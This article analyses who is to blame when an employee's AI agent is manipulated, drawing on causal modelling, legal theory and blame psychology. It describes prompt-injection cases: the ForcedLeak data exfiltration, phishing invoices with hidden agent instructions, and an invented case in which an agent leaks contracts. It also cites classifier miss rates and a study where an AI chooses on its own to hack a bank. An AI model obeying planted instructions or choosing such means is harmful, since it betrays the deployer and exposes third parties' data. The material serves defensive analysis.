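# Who is responsible when an employee's AI agent is manipulated: blame, design and the analysis of security failures

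## Delegating work to an AI agent that an attacker can manipulate

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that chooses and carries out actions, such as reading files or sending messages, to complete a task a person gave it. Companies now let employees give agents some of their office work, such as filing expenses, sorting email and checking invoices against orders. The agent needs access to company systems to do this work, and it also reads material from outside the company. An outsider can plant instructions in that material that lead the agent to use its access against the company.

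When a manipulated agent causes harm, several people and firms have played a part. An employee set the task and perhaps clicked "approve", someone else decided which files the agent could open, and at least one other company usually built the software. Investigators, managers and sometimes courts then have to decide what failed and who is responsible. People in computer security have debated a similar question for decades, mostly about employees who clicked on a malicious link or chose a weak password.

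### The model and the harness

Unlike a chatbot, which answers and stops, an agent works in a loop. It plans a step, takes it, observes the result and adjusts, until it finishes the task or needs to consult a person. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes the photographs, picks out the amounts and files the claim, and the company's system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent has no record of the cap, so it asks whether it may fetch the expense policy from the shared drive. The employee agrees, and the agent continues.

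When the task began, nobody had planned for the agent to use the shared drive. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, describes a division of work in which people set the goals, constraints and permissions and the system carries out the actions. An employee therefore often cannot know, when delegating a task, which actions it will involve.

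The model is the trained part of the agent. It takes in and produces text, but cannot open a file by itself. The harness is the software around the model that carries out its actions, enforces permissions and asks the user for approval. When the model's output calls for a document, the harness fetches it and adds its contents to the model's next input. Definitions of "harness" vary, even within Anthropic. *Trustworthy agents in practice* uses the word only for the instructions and guardrails and counts tools separately, while *Agent Harness Design* (2026) includes the tools and the loop. The broader definition is more useful for tracing a failure. Every action passes through the harness, so it is a natural place to log, check or stop actions, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* notes.

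Different companies may provide these parts. The developer trains the model, the vendor sells the agent product, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. One company may have several of these roles. Anthropic, for example, trains the Claude models, sells the coding agent Claude Code and uses it in-house. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, calls agent security a shared responsibility, in which developers defend the model against manipulation, deployers limit access and monitor the agent, and users decide how much to entrust to it. This division of duties doesn't settle who is responsible when several parties neglect theirs at once.

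### How an agent comes to hold an employee's access

The quickest way to make an agent useful is to give it access that already exists. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards institute, describes several ways this happens. Employees give agents their own passwords. Builders give them long-lived keys, which are strings of characters that work for anyone who holds them. An agent installed on a laptop runs under the employee's account and can do whatever the employee can. Organisations assign agents roles, which are ready-made sets of permissions, that allow more than the task requires.

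Sharing a password or account also makes the log less useful, because it shows the clerk's name whether the clerk or the agent acted. This undermines what security engineers call non-repudiation, which means that whoever carried out a transaction can't credibly deny it afterwards. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied to the person or system that operates it, with only the permissions its job requires. Established standards already support much of this for use inside companies. This affects what can fairly be expected of an administrator in 2026, since limiting an agent's permissions takes more work but doesn't require new technology.

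*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026) uses a scenario to show the danger of giving an agent broad access. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In the scenario, an organisation lets an agent handle procurement. To reduce friction, it gives the agent access to the financial systems, email and contract files, and reviews those permissions only at the start. An attacker then compromises a minor tool connected to the agent and gains all of the agent's access. The attacker alters contracts and approves payments, and the logs look legitimate because they record every action under a trusted identity.

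The same guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. But the risk depends at least as much on what the agent can access as on the task. For example, using an agent to check invoices is riskier if it can also open every contract the company has signed.

### Why content can mislead the model

Prompt injection is an attack in which instructions planted in content an agent reads lead it to act for the attacker. Security writers call this the indirect form; in the direct form, the user types the malicious text. The attack works because of how language models process text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains this by comparing it with SQL injection, an older attack in which text that a stranger enters in a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can reliably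 prevent SQL injection by telling the database engine which part of a query is the command and which is data, so that the engine never executes the data.

A language model has no such division to enforce. The user's request, the vendor's instructions and the contents of a supplier's invoice all arrive in one sequence of tokens, or fragments of text, and the model predicts what comes next. David C gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's scoring system to approve it. Developers can train a model to give some sources priority, or mark outside text as data. These measures make attacks harder but do not create a boundary. Anthropic trains its models to recognise injections and monitors live traffic for them, but says that even together its safeguards do not guarantee protection.

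Kürtz (2026), in *Towards Modeling Cybersecurity Behavior of Humans in Organizations*, instead treats injection as a form of social engineering, the manipulation of people through persuasive language, with the agent in the employee's place. The choice of comparison matters when someone assigns blame, because a missing boundary sounds like a product defect, while falling for a plausible message sounds like a lapse.

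Security engineers also have an older name for this situation, the "confused deputy". Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The company's compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write in a system directory so that it could save usage statistics there. Customers could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, it overwrote the billing records.

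Hardy asked who was to blame, and did not blame the code that wrote the file. That code was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong when somebody gave the compiler the extra permission. The compiler had some authority from each of two parties and could not indicate whose authority it was using for which job. Hardy's solution was to give the program a specific token for each file it might write, so that the same token both named the file and granted the right to write to it.

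An agent that reads a stranger's invoice while using an employee's access is in the same position as Hardy's compiler. Hardy could repair the compiler, but David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", and that organisations should manage the remaining risk or keep such systems away from jobs that cannot tolerate it. This argument applies to the model, not necessarily to every system built around one. The Frontier Model Forum describes a design named CaMeL that turns the user's request into restricted code and tracks where each piece of data came from, so that outside text cannot silently take over the commands.

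Easier precautions restrict what the agent can do. The Forum passes on a rule of thumb that the danger rises sharply when one agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. David C cites a stricter rule, from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model should have only a party's privileges while it processes that party's information. If this rule were applied literally, an agent reading a supplier's invoice could see no more than the supplier can, so it would struggle to do its task of comparing the invoice with the company's internal records.

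According to an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly, researchers at the security firm Noma disclosed a flaw called ForcedLeak in the business software company Salesforce's agent platform in September 2025. Text planted in a public enquiry form stayed in the customer database until an employee, doing ordinary work, asked the agent to process that entry. The agent then carried out the planted request along with the employee's, and sent customer data to an outside server. The researchers had bought the server's address for about five dollars after its registration lapsed, and it was still on a list of trusted destinations.

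Noma's researchers were demonstrating a weakness, but criminals have since used the method. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails that target both the human reader and the AI assistant. On 22 October 2026, the email-security firm Sublime Security observed fake invoices for around $88,000, sent mostly to financial controllers. The invoices contained instructions for email agents, hidden from human readers, according to *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026).

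### Security roles and who performs them

A security role is a task on which protection depends, whether a person or an agent does it. Software now performs part of almost every such role. Kürtz treats security roles as a division of tasks among employees, which may be explicit, as in an IT security department, or implicit. Anyone who answers an agent's requests to allow or refuse a single action (permission prompts) has a security role, even if no job description mentions it.

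| Security role | What people do | What software does |
|---|---|---|
| Granting access | An administrator assigns permissions; an employee lends a password | An access system issues a short-lived permission for one task |
| Setting the rules for approval | Designers and administrators decide which actions need a person's consent | The harness applies those rules |
| Screening content | A reader judges whether an email or invoice looks wrong | A filter scans content before the model processes it |
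| Judging a request | An employee answers a permission prompt | A classifier or a fixed rule allows or blocks the action |
| Noticing something wrong | An employee spots an odd result | Monitoring software flags unusual activity |
| Reporting and sorting alerts | An employee reports a suspicious message; an analyst assesses it | An automated analyst sorts the reports |

The last row describes a product already on sale, Sublime Security's software for handling the suspicious emails that employees report, from first assessment to removal. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval.

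Judging requests is the role that has moved furthest from the user. By default, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. People tire of this and stop looking closely, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a substitute. Software scans what the agent is about to read and adds a warning if the content looks like an attack. A second model, the classifier, judges proposed actions that simpler rules have not already cleared. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. If it refuses three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, the system returns the decision to a person.

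The O'Reilly article objects to using a second model in this role because it would have the same weakness as the first. It recommends fixed rules in ordinary code, such as a payment limit or a list of permitted recipients. Anthropic's design answers part of the objection by withholding both the outside content and the agent's own explanations from the classifier. Fixed rules have to be thought of beforehand, and the article concedes that some judgements, such as whether an email is phishing, can't be reduced to a rule. When a rule does cover a request, the person who wrote the rule made the judgement, perhaps months before the attack.

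### The invoice case

The invoice case is an invented incident, though each of its steps resembles something that agencies, vendors or researchers have described.

1. A manager in a purchasing department sets a target for how much the team should use the company's AI agent.
2. An administrator connects the agent to the company's files. The work requires the invoices and the purchase records, but the administrator gives the agent a role that can read the whole shared drive, confidential contracts included.
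3. An attacker sends the company a supplier invoice that hides instructions for an agent.
4. A purchasing clerk asks the agent to reconcile the month's supplier invoices, which means checking them against orders and payments.
5. The agent reads the attacker's invoice among the others and follows the hidden instructions. It collects contracts from the shared drive and prepares a message to an outside address.
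6. The agent asks the clerk to approve "send reconciliation report". The prompt shows neither the address nor the attachments, and it is the clerk's 61st that day.
7. The clerk approves, and the harness sends the contracts to the outside address.

Eight parties have some connection with the outcome:

- The attacker wrote the instructions, and is the only person who wanted this result.
- The clerk delegated a routine task and approved the message.
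- The administrator chose the role.
- The manager set the target and never touched the agent.
- The deployer, which employs all three, chose the product and decided how to supervise its use.
- The vendor built the harness, including the wording of the prompt.
- The developer trained the model that followed the planted text.
- The agent carried out the actions, and whether it belongs on a list of parties at all is a matter of dispute.

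The causes of the breach are the acts and conditions that made a difference to it. A narrower role would have kept the contracts out of reach, and a refusal at step 6 would have stopped the message. It is less clear whether the manager's target made a difference, since the clerk might have used the agent anyway. Responsibility concerns whose job it was to get each of those things right. Blame is a judgement that someone acted worse than could fairly be expected, so it needs one standard for a clerk facing a 61st prompt and another for an administrator choosing a role. It is an open question whether an investigator who writes "human error" against step 7 has explained the breach or only named its last step.

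Approval depends on what the clerk agreed to, given the words on the screen. Control depends on who had both the knowledge and the power to prevent the loss. Accountability is the duty to explain the loss and answer for it, which the deployer may have even if none of its staff deserves blame. Liability is the legal duty to bear the cost of harm or a penalty for it, and here it also involves the suppliers, because a stranger now has their contracts.

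## What it means to cause a security failure and to be responsible for it

Who caused the leak in the invoice case and who is responsible for it are separate questions, because a person can cause a security failure without doing anything wrong, and wrongdoing does not always cause the failure that follows it.

### Cause, responsibility, fault and accountability

Calling something a cause implies no criticism. The clerk's approval and the agent's ability to send messages were both causes of the leak. Responsibility depends on whose job something was. The administrator was responsible for choosing the agent's role, and the clerk was responsible for answering its prompts. Someone is at fault when they do such a job worse than others could fairly expect, and to blame them is to claim that they did.

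The clerk's fault depends on whether a careful person would have refused after seeing the same prompt, which showed neither the address nor the attachments. If a colleague had broken company rules by lending out a password that the attacker never used, that colleague would be at fault but would not have caused the failure. The deployer is accountable to its suppliers whether or not anyone was at fault.

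In law, too, causing harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for responsibility, as an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains. An employer may have to pay for harm an employee caused, while a person whose lawful conduct causes harm may owe nothing.

### The but-for test

Lawyers usually test for a cause by asking whether the harm would have happened without the act. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Causation in the Law* calls this by far the dominant explicit test in criminal law and in tort, the law of compensation for wrongs. In the invoice case, the hidden text, the broad role and the clerk's approval all pass the test, because removing any one of them would have prevented the leak. The clerk's decision to delegate and the vendor's decision to sell the product pass it too.

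Engineers have begun to apply much the same test to agents by rerunning them. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step in the record of a failed run and repeats everything that depends on it. The step counts as a cause if any of several replacements turns the failure into a success. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, built a similar tool, partly because an agent usually decides on a harmful action at an earlier step than the one where it carries it out. In the invoice case, the agent sent the contracts at step 7 but was already following the attacker's plan at step 5. Neither tool can rerun the clerk's decision, so whether a clearer prompt would have led the clerk to refuse remains a matter of judgement.

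The but-for test fails when two causes act at once and either alone would have been enough. In the standard example, two huntsmen fire at the same moment and each shot is fatal. The victim would still have died if only one of them had fired, so under the test neither huntsman caused the death.

The same problem arises in a variant of the invoice case. Suppose the agent could also send data through a web request, which the harness allowed without approval, and the contracts left by both routes at once. If the clerk had refused approval, the contracts would still have gone out over the web, and if an administrator had closed the web route, they would still have gone out in the message. Under the but-for test, then, neither the approval nor the open web route caused the leak.

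The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré described an alternative, which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed into the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"). Under this test, a factor is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that were together enough to produce the harm but would not have been enough without it. The approval passes as part of a set with the hidden text and the broad role, and the web route passes in the same way.

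Halpern (2014), a computer scientist, objects in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* that the NESS test never defines "sufficient". In one of Wright's examples, a woman drinks poisoned tea, and someone shoots her dead before the poison takes effect. The poison and the drinking still look sufficient for her death, so the poisoner seems to count as a cause even though the gunman killed her. Wright replies that the set of sufficient conditions must also include her being alive when the poison took effect, which she was not. Halpern doubts that this helps and prefers to write down how each event depends on the others.

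### Causal models and degrees of responsibility

A structural causal model does this with variables and equations. Each variable stands for something that could have been otherwise, and each equation calculates one variable from others. The equations work in only one direction. In Halpern's example, dropping a match can start a forest fire, but starting the fire some other way does not make anyone drop a match. To find out what would have happened, the analyst sets one variable directly and recalculates those that depend on it.

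For the invoice case, let the hidden instruction, the broad role and the approval each have the value 1 if present and 0 if absent. The leak happens only if all three are present:

Leak = min(instruction, role, approval)

With the extra web route, the data needs only one of two ways out:

Leak = min(instruction, role, max(approval, web route))

Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined a cause by relaxing the but-for test. Roughly, a factor is a cause if the outcome would depend on it after some permitted changes to other parts of the model. Further conditions prevent a factor from counting as a cause when it played no part in the outcome. If the web route were closed, the leak would depend on the clerk's approval, so the approval counts as a cause even when both routes were open.

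In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern (2004) define a factor's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that factor. Anything that is not a cause scores 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each supporter scores 1, because any one of them could have reversed the result by switching. If the candidate wins 11–0, five others would have to switch before one supporter's vote mattered, so each scores 1/6.

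The scores for the two versions of the invoice case are as follows:

| Factor | Approved message is the only route | Data also leaves by the web route |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | 1 | 1 |
| Broad role | 1 | 1 |
| Clerk's approval | 1 | 1/2 |
| Open web route | Not in the model | 1/2 |

In the original case, removing any one of the three factors prevents the leak, so k is 0 and each factor scores 1. The scores add up to 3 because they are not shares of a fixed total. Du and Chen (2026) make the same point in *Audita* about their use of the measure on AI agents and human supervisors. The clerk's approval came last, but this does not affect its score, which is the same as that of the attacker's instruction. Causal analysis alone therefore cannot single out the clerk.

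The result is different if the agent would have tried the web route only after a refusal. The web route then carried no data and scores 0, provided the model includes a variable for which route the data took. Without that variable, both routes score 1/2, as before. The company should close the web route in either case because the next attacker may use it, so the scores for one leak are a poor guide to what needs repair.

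The measure is more useful for repairs when an analyst applies it to a case where nothing goes wrong. Chockler and Halpern point out that if a component scores 1 for a good outcome, the system cannot do without it. If the clerk had refused the malicious prompt, that refusal would have scored 1 for keeping the contracts safe, because nothing else protected them. If a narrower role had also protected them, the refusal would have scored 1/2, meaning that the company no longer depended on the clerk alone.

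### The clerk's degree of blame

The scores so far are calculated as if all the facts were known, but the clerk did not know that the prompt was malicious. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame is the expected degree of responsibility, averaged over the situations a person thought possible before acting and weighted by how likely each seemed. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Exactly one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which. The one who has it has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each thinks the bullet is equally likely to be anyone's, every marksman has a degree of blame of 1/10.

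Suppose the clerk reasonably believed that one prompt in a thousand was malicious. If the prompt was harmless, approving it would cause no leak and the degree of responsibility would be 0. If it was malicious, the approval would be decisive and the degree of responsibility would be 1:

Degree of blame = (0.999 × 0) + (0.001 × 1) = 0.001

If the clerk also knew that a malicious agent would send the data over the web at the same time, the figure would be 0.0005.

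The degree of blame depends heavily on whose knowledge the analyst uses. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. Judged by what the doctor knew, the degree of blame is 0. A lawyer might argue that the doctor should have known, which would make the degree of blame high. Suppose the agent's prompt had shown an unfamiliar address and forty attached contracts, and a careful clerk would have put the chance of an attack at 30%. The degree of blame would then be 0.3. After the leak, everyone knows that the prompt was malicious, and the same calculation gives 1. Halpern notes that different legal theories have used all three standards: what the person knew, what they should have known and what they knew afterwards. An investigator who uses the last standard judges the clerk by information that nobody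 had when the clerk approved the message.

The degree of blame also depends on the period considered. At 61 prompts a day, the clerk would see 1,220 in a month of 20 working days. If one in a thousand is malicious, independently of the others, the chance of at least one malicious prompt that month is about 70%. An administrator who knew this rate and expected the clerk to approve everything would have a degree of blame of about 0.7 for a leak during the month. But a clerk who decided on the first day to approve every prompt unread would have the same degree of blame. The difference between 0.001 and 0.7 comes from comparing one click with a month-long policy.

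This measure is far from blame in the ordinary sense. Suppose the attacker sends the same invoice to many companies and expects it to work at one in a thousand. The attacker's degree of blame for the leak at this company is then 0.001, the same as the clerk's. Chockler and Halpern say they deliberately left out intentions and alternative actions, although moral judgements need both.

### Why choosing a root cause requires a value judgement

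Incident reports often name one "root cause". Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, call the choice among contributing factors "cause selection", and note that it arises in AI incidents before any question of proof. The philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that the real cause was the whole set of conditions, and that nobody had a right to call only one of them the cause.

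Hart and Honoré defended the ordinary way of picking out causes. People say that a spark caused a fire and treat the oxygen as a background condition, because oxygen is normally present. They trace harm back to something abnormal or to a deliberate human act, and usually stop there. According to Lipton, in *Causation Outside the Law*, Hart and Honoré held that the distinction between causes and background conditions is often a matter of fact, not legal policy. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds that experimental psychology supports both of their principles. That is good evidence about how people choose causes, but it doesn't establish that investigators should choose them the same way.

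The principle about deliberate acts identifies the attacker as the cause. It would also clear the administrator, who chose the broad role before the attack. This fits the moral difference between them but is of little use to the company, which cannot change how attackers behave and limits access because somebody may attack. The older encyclopedia entry reports a related objection, that criteria for explaining an event may be wrong for deciding who is responsible for it.

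The principle about abnormality depends on what counts as normal. In *Cause and Norm*, Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) include what usually happens, what rules or morality require, and how something ought to function. They describe a university department where administrative assistants may take pens from the receptionist's desk but professors may not. A professor and an assistant each take one, and the receptionist runs out. People tended to agree that the professor caused the problem and to disagree that the assistant did, though both acts contributed in the same way. The effect also appeared in a story about a short circuit, where one of two wires was out of place and nobody was to blame. Hitchcock and Knobe argue that judging causes this way is useful because it directs attention to what people should change.

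In the invoice case, these norms point to different root causes:

- If normal means usual, the malicious invoice stands out. Broad roles are common in the company, and the clerk had already dealt with sixty prompts that day.
- If normal means following written rules, the clerk may stand out. A handbook that tells employees to check every prompt makes the approval a violation, even if everyone else approves prompts in the same way.
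- If normal means working as a secure system should, the broad role stands out. NIST's advice is to give an agent only the permissions its job requires, and this agent had far more.

The facts are the same in all three, so an investigator who names one root cause has also decided which norm to apply. Halpern sees the same difficulty in his own framework, because once a model includes a ranking of what is normal, the modeller can reject any causal claim by choosing a suitable ranking. He suggests looking for norms outside the model, such as a legal standard for the strength of seat belts. Published security advice could provide such a norm here, so that a company could not excuse an agent's broad role by pointing out that all its agents had one.

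Narrowing the broad role is the best way to prevent the next leak. It would protect the contracts from any similar invoice, while a reminder to the clerk would help only if the clerk then noticed the attack. Hitchcock and Knobe accept that the way people usually choose causes does not always lead them to the best remedy. The company can also change the role without blaming the administrator, who may have followed its normal practice and had no time to do better.

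Experts also disagree when there is no attacker or careless employee. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three specialists to mark the steps that led to failure in 289 records of AI agents working together. The specialists differed in up to about 60% of cases, largely because they had different ideas of what the agents should have done. In one example, one analyst expected the agents to search the web first, while another thought it acceptable to start by writing code. This was a small panel judging ordinary task failures, but the disagreement had the same source as in the invoice case.

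An investigator can also decline to name a single cause. *CARE* (2026), which describes a system for improving customer-service agents, recommends rerunning failures while separately varying the model, its instructions and its tools. If this does not isolate the cause, the system labels the failure "multi-cause or unknown". One purpose of this procedure is to avoid training a model to work around a broken tool. A company makes a similar mistake when it retrains its clerks to make up for an uninformative prompt.

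### Whether the scores are too precise

Critics can object that the scores make a disputed judgement look like a measurement. Halpern calls the 1/(k+1) formula "naive" and discusses alternatives such as 1/2^k, which would give each voter in the 11–0 election 1/32 instead of 1/6. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a paper on responsibility measures for database queries, holds that there is no single valid measure.

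The Shapley value, an alternative measure from game theory, does divide responsibility into shares. It takes every order in which the factors could be added, credits the factor that completes the leak in each, and averages the results. In the original invoice case, each of the three factors gets 1/3. When the data leaves by both routes, the instruction and the role get 5/12 each, while the approval and the web route get 1/12 each. The approval therefore counts for a fifth as much as the role, compared with half as much on Chockler and Halpern's measure. Both measures rank the factors in the same order, but the facts of the case don't determine which ratio is right.

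Another approach considers each party's chance of preventing the harm. In an example from *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a party with an 80% chance of stopping an outcome bears more responsibility than one with a 40% chance. By this measure, a clerk who had little chance of spotting the attack would bear less responsibility than an administrator who could certainly have kept the contracts out of reach. In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), Qi, Schölkopf and Jin object that methods based on causal contribution can put too much blame on whoever contributes most. They judge an AI system partly by what it ought to have known. Under their rules, if people working without the AI would have avoided the harm, responsibility falls on the AI and on whoever designed its way of calling for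 human help. A clerk checking invoices by hand would not have sent the contracts out, so the clerk would not be held responsible under these rules.

Halpern defends causal models on the grounds that they at least show where people disagree. Two investigators with different scores can compare their equations and find, for example, that one left out the web route. They can then argue about which model better describes what happened, which he considers an advantage. This is a good reason to write the model down, but it does not justify using the scores to divide a bill or choose whom to discipline.

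Du and Chen try to prevent that misuse by reporting separately which duties applied, who breached them, whether the breach made a difference and what harm followed. Their example of why this matters is an insider who releases a harmful command only when an innocent party sends a routine message. That message is a but-for cause of the harm, with a score of 1, but their system does not find the innocent party culpable without a breach of duty. Whether it would find the clerk culpable depends on the duty the company recorded beforehand. The clerk might have met a duty to read each prompt before answering, but clicking would have breached a duty never to approve a malicious message.

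## How people divide blame between humans and AI systems

Investigators, managers and jurors usually learn what happened and judge the people involved, without calculating a degree of responsibility. Psychologists have run many experiments on how people assign blame, which may differ from how they should. The results still matter to the clerk and the administrator in the invoice case, because people with ordinary habits of judgement would decide what happens to them.

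### The path model of blame

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, proposed that people arrive at blame by settling a series of questions, usually in this order:

1. Did something happen that violated a norm?
2. Did a person or group cause it?
3. Did they bring it about intentionally?
4. If so, do their reasons justify it?
5. If not, should they have prevented it, and could they have?

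They call this the path model, because the answer to the third question leads to either the fourth or the fifth. The fifth has two parts, obligation and capacity. An obligation often comes from a person's role. Capacity means being able to foresee the harm and stop it. According to the model, people blame someone for an unintended harm only if they find or assume that the person had both. They don't have to ask the questions consciously, and they can skip any they have already answered.

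In the invoice case, only the attacker intended the leak. The clerk was obliged to answer prompts with care and could have refused this one, but the prompt was so vague that the clerk had little chance of foreseeing the harm. The administrator was obliged to set permissions well and could have followed published advice to choose a narrower role. Someone who knew all this and followed the path model would blame the administrator more than the clerk.

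In practice, people may not think of the administrator at all. Malle and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants blamed a driver more for a freak accident when the researchers drew attention to the precaution of putting on seat belts. In the invoice case, the clerk's refusal is probably the easiest precaution to imagine, because the clerk could have refused with one click just before the loss, while the effect of a narrower role takes longer to explain.

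People also blame experts more. In three experiments in *Counterfactuals, Control, and Causation*, participants rated people with relevant knowledge as more of a cause than people without it, even when both acted the same way. Participants could think of more ways the knowledgeable person might have prevented the outcome. This would count against an administrator with security training. It could also count against a clerk who had taken a course on prompt injection, even though the course would not have made the prompt the clerk saw any more informative.

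### When the AI chooses the means

Carro and Lagnado ran five online studies with participants from the UK and the US. Participants read a story in which an AI system hacks hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank after an exchange with a user. They then rated each party's blame separately from 0 to 100, so the ratings need not add up to 100.

In the first study, with 50 participants, the user asked the AI only to "generate money quickly", and the AI decided on its own to hack. Participants gave the AI a mean blame rating of 78.4 and the user 45. They also rated the AI as more of a cause than the user (80.4 versus 42.2).

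The second study divided about 160 people among three versions of the story:

| What the user did | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Told the AI to hack the bank | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| Asked for money, and the AI chose to hack | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| Mentioned needing campaign funds, and the AI chose both goal and means | 73.2 | 49.4 |

Blame depended mostly on who chose the illegal means. Whether the AI also chose the goal made almost no difference. The user in the last version did not tell the AI to raise money but still received a mean blame rating of 49.4, so an employee who makes a harmless request may still receive substantial blame.

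The third study, with 160 participants, reversed the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking. Combined with the second study, this shows how participants judged a human and an AI that had done the same thing:

| Contribution | Blame if human | Blame if AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hacking | 86.8 | 57.3 |
| Carried out an order to hack | 87.1 | 47.5 |
| Asked only for money | 49.7 | 25.9 |
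| Chose to hack and did it | 93.9 | 73.8 |

Participants blamed the human 20 to 40 points more than the AI for the same contribution. The gap was largest when the contribution was carrying out an order. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human as freer to refuse than an AI.

The fourth study added the company that developed the AI. In one version, the company's own tests had shown that the system could attack banks, but the company released it anyway to beat competitors. The user then ordered the hacking, and mean blame was 77.8 for the developer and 49.2 for the AI. In the other version, the developer had skipped the tests and the user had asked only for money. Adding the developer had little effect on ratings of the AI in either version. Ratings of the user fell, and the drop was significant where the user had asked only for money, even though in this study that user had also left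 the system unsupervised.

In the fifth study, the researchers described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. This is close to the distinction between model and harness. When the user had asked only for money, mean blame was 69.9 for the model, 79.3 for the tool and 28.2 for the user. The user's score had been 49.7 when the AI was described as a single system, although the user had done the same thing. People may therefore blame a clerk less if an incident report describes the agent's components than if it refers only to "the AI".

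The invoice case resembles two of these stories. Like the user who asked only for money, the clerk set a harmless goal and did not choose the means. But the agent did not choose them freely either, because it was following the attacker's instructions. The second study suggests that people would assign the agent blame of about 74 if they see it as having chosen to do harm, and about 47 if they see it as carrying out an order. Carro and Lagnado did not test a story in which a third party deceives the AI.

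Experiments disagree on whether people generally blame AI less than humans. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) found no general difference in blame between AI agents, humans and groups such as corporations. However, participants blamed an AI less when it caused harm than when it took the same risk and caused none. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), a study of bail decisions, also reported similar blame for AI systems and humans. The gap that Carro and Lagnado found may therefore be specific to bank hacking, or to cases where a human and an AI appear in the same story.

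### Where blame goes when the AI cannot bear it

Courts cannot order an AI system to pay compensation, so blame that people place on it has to go elsewhere or disappear. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, studied where it goes, using 199 people in the US as mock jurors. Each judged two of four invented lawsuits over $100,000 losses, in three phases:

1. They divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and the company that had built and offered it.
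2. The researchers told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and they divided the fault again among the other three.
3. They learned legal rules for turning fault into compensation and divided it once more. The rules rarely changed their findings much.

Of the 190 participants whose answers passed the checks on both cases, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. Participants who attributed planning or feelings to the AI systems they used were hardly more likely to blame the AI, so believing that AI has a mind explains little of this blame.

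The lawsuit closest to the invoice case concerned two business owners who shared a server. One gave an AI agent the password and asked it to fix his slow website. The agent found the server full and, without asking, deleted old files that mostly belonged to the other owner. One participant gave the AI 65% of the fault because it hadn't checked with anyone first. Another gave it 35%, reasoning that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it. In the second phase, participants assigned an average of 41% of the fault to the owner who had lost his data. He had set up the shared password and ignored two emails recommending backups.

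Nguyen and colleagues then examined the individual judgements in which the AI had received some of the blame, to see who received that blame in the second phase. Some of it moved to the victim or the user in 73% of these judgements by one measure, and in 27% by another. The two measures use different criteria for whether blame stayed where it belonged.

Three participants show the difference. In the first phase, each gave 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Their second answers were:

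| Participant | Victim | Company | User | Moved, if the company should take the AI's whole share? | Moved, if the other shares should grow in proportion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 55 | 35 | No | No |
| Second | 12 | 47 | 41 | Yes | No |
| Third | 25 | 30 | 45 | Yes | Yes |

The first participant gave the AI's 15 points to the company. The second divided each of the other three parties' shares by 0.85, which kept them in the same proportions. The third moved blame towards the victim and the user by either measure, and left the company with less blame than it had at the start.

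Blame moved in 71 of 97 judgements by the first measure: to the user alone in 31, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. It moved in 26 of 95 by the second measure, for which Nguyen and colleagues had to leave out two judgements that had given the AI all the fault. The higher figure depends on the view that a company should answer for everything its AI does, which the researchers consider but do not fully endorse. Someone who rejects that view has no reason to count the second participant's answer as a shift of blame. The lower figure is better evidence that people saw the victim or user as relatively more at fault once they could no longer blame the AI. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to Madeleine Elish's "moral crumple zone", her term for a person who absorbs blame for a system they barely controlled.

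The experiment also tested the path model, which predicted fairly well which party would get more blame but predicted poorly how much each would get. Participants answered yes or no to whether each party had caused the harm, intended it, should have prevented it and could have prevented it. When two parties had both caused the harm unintentionally, the one with more obligation and capacity received at least as much fault in 84% of cases, against 58% expected by chance. When participants gave identical answers for two parties, the parties' shares of fault were within ten points of each other in only 37% of cases, against 27% expected by chance.

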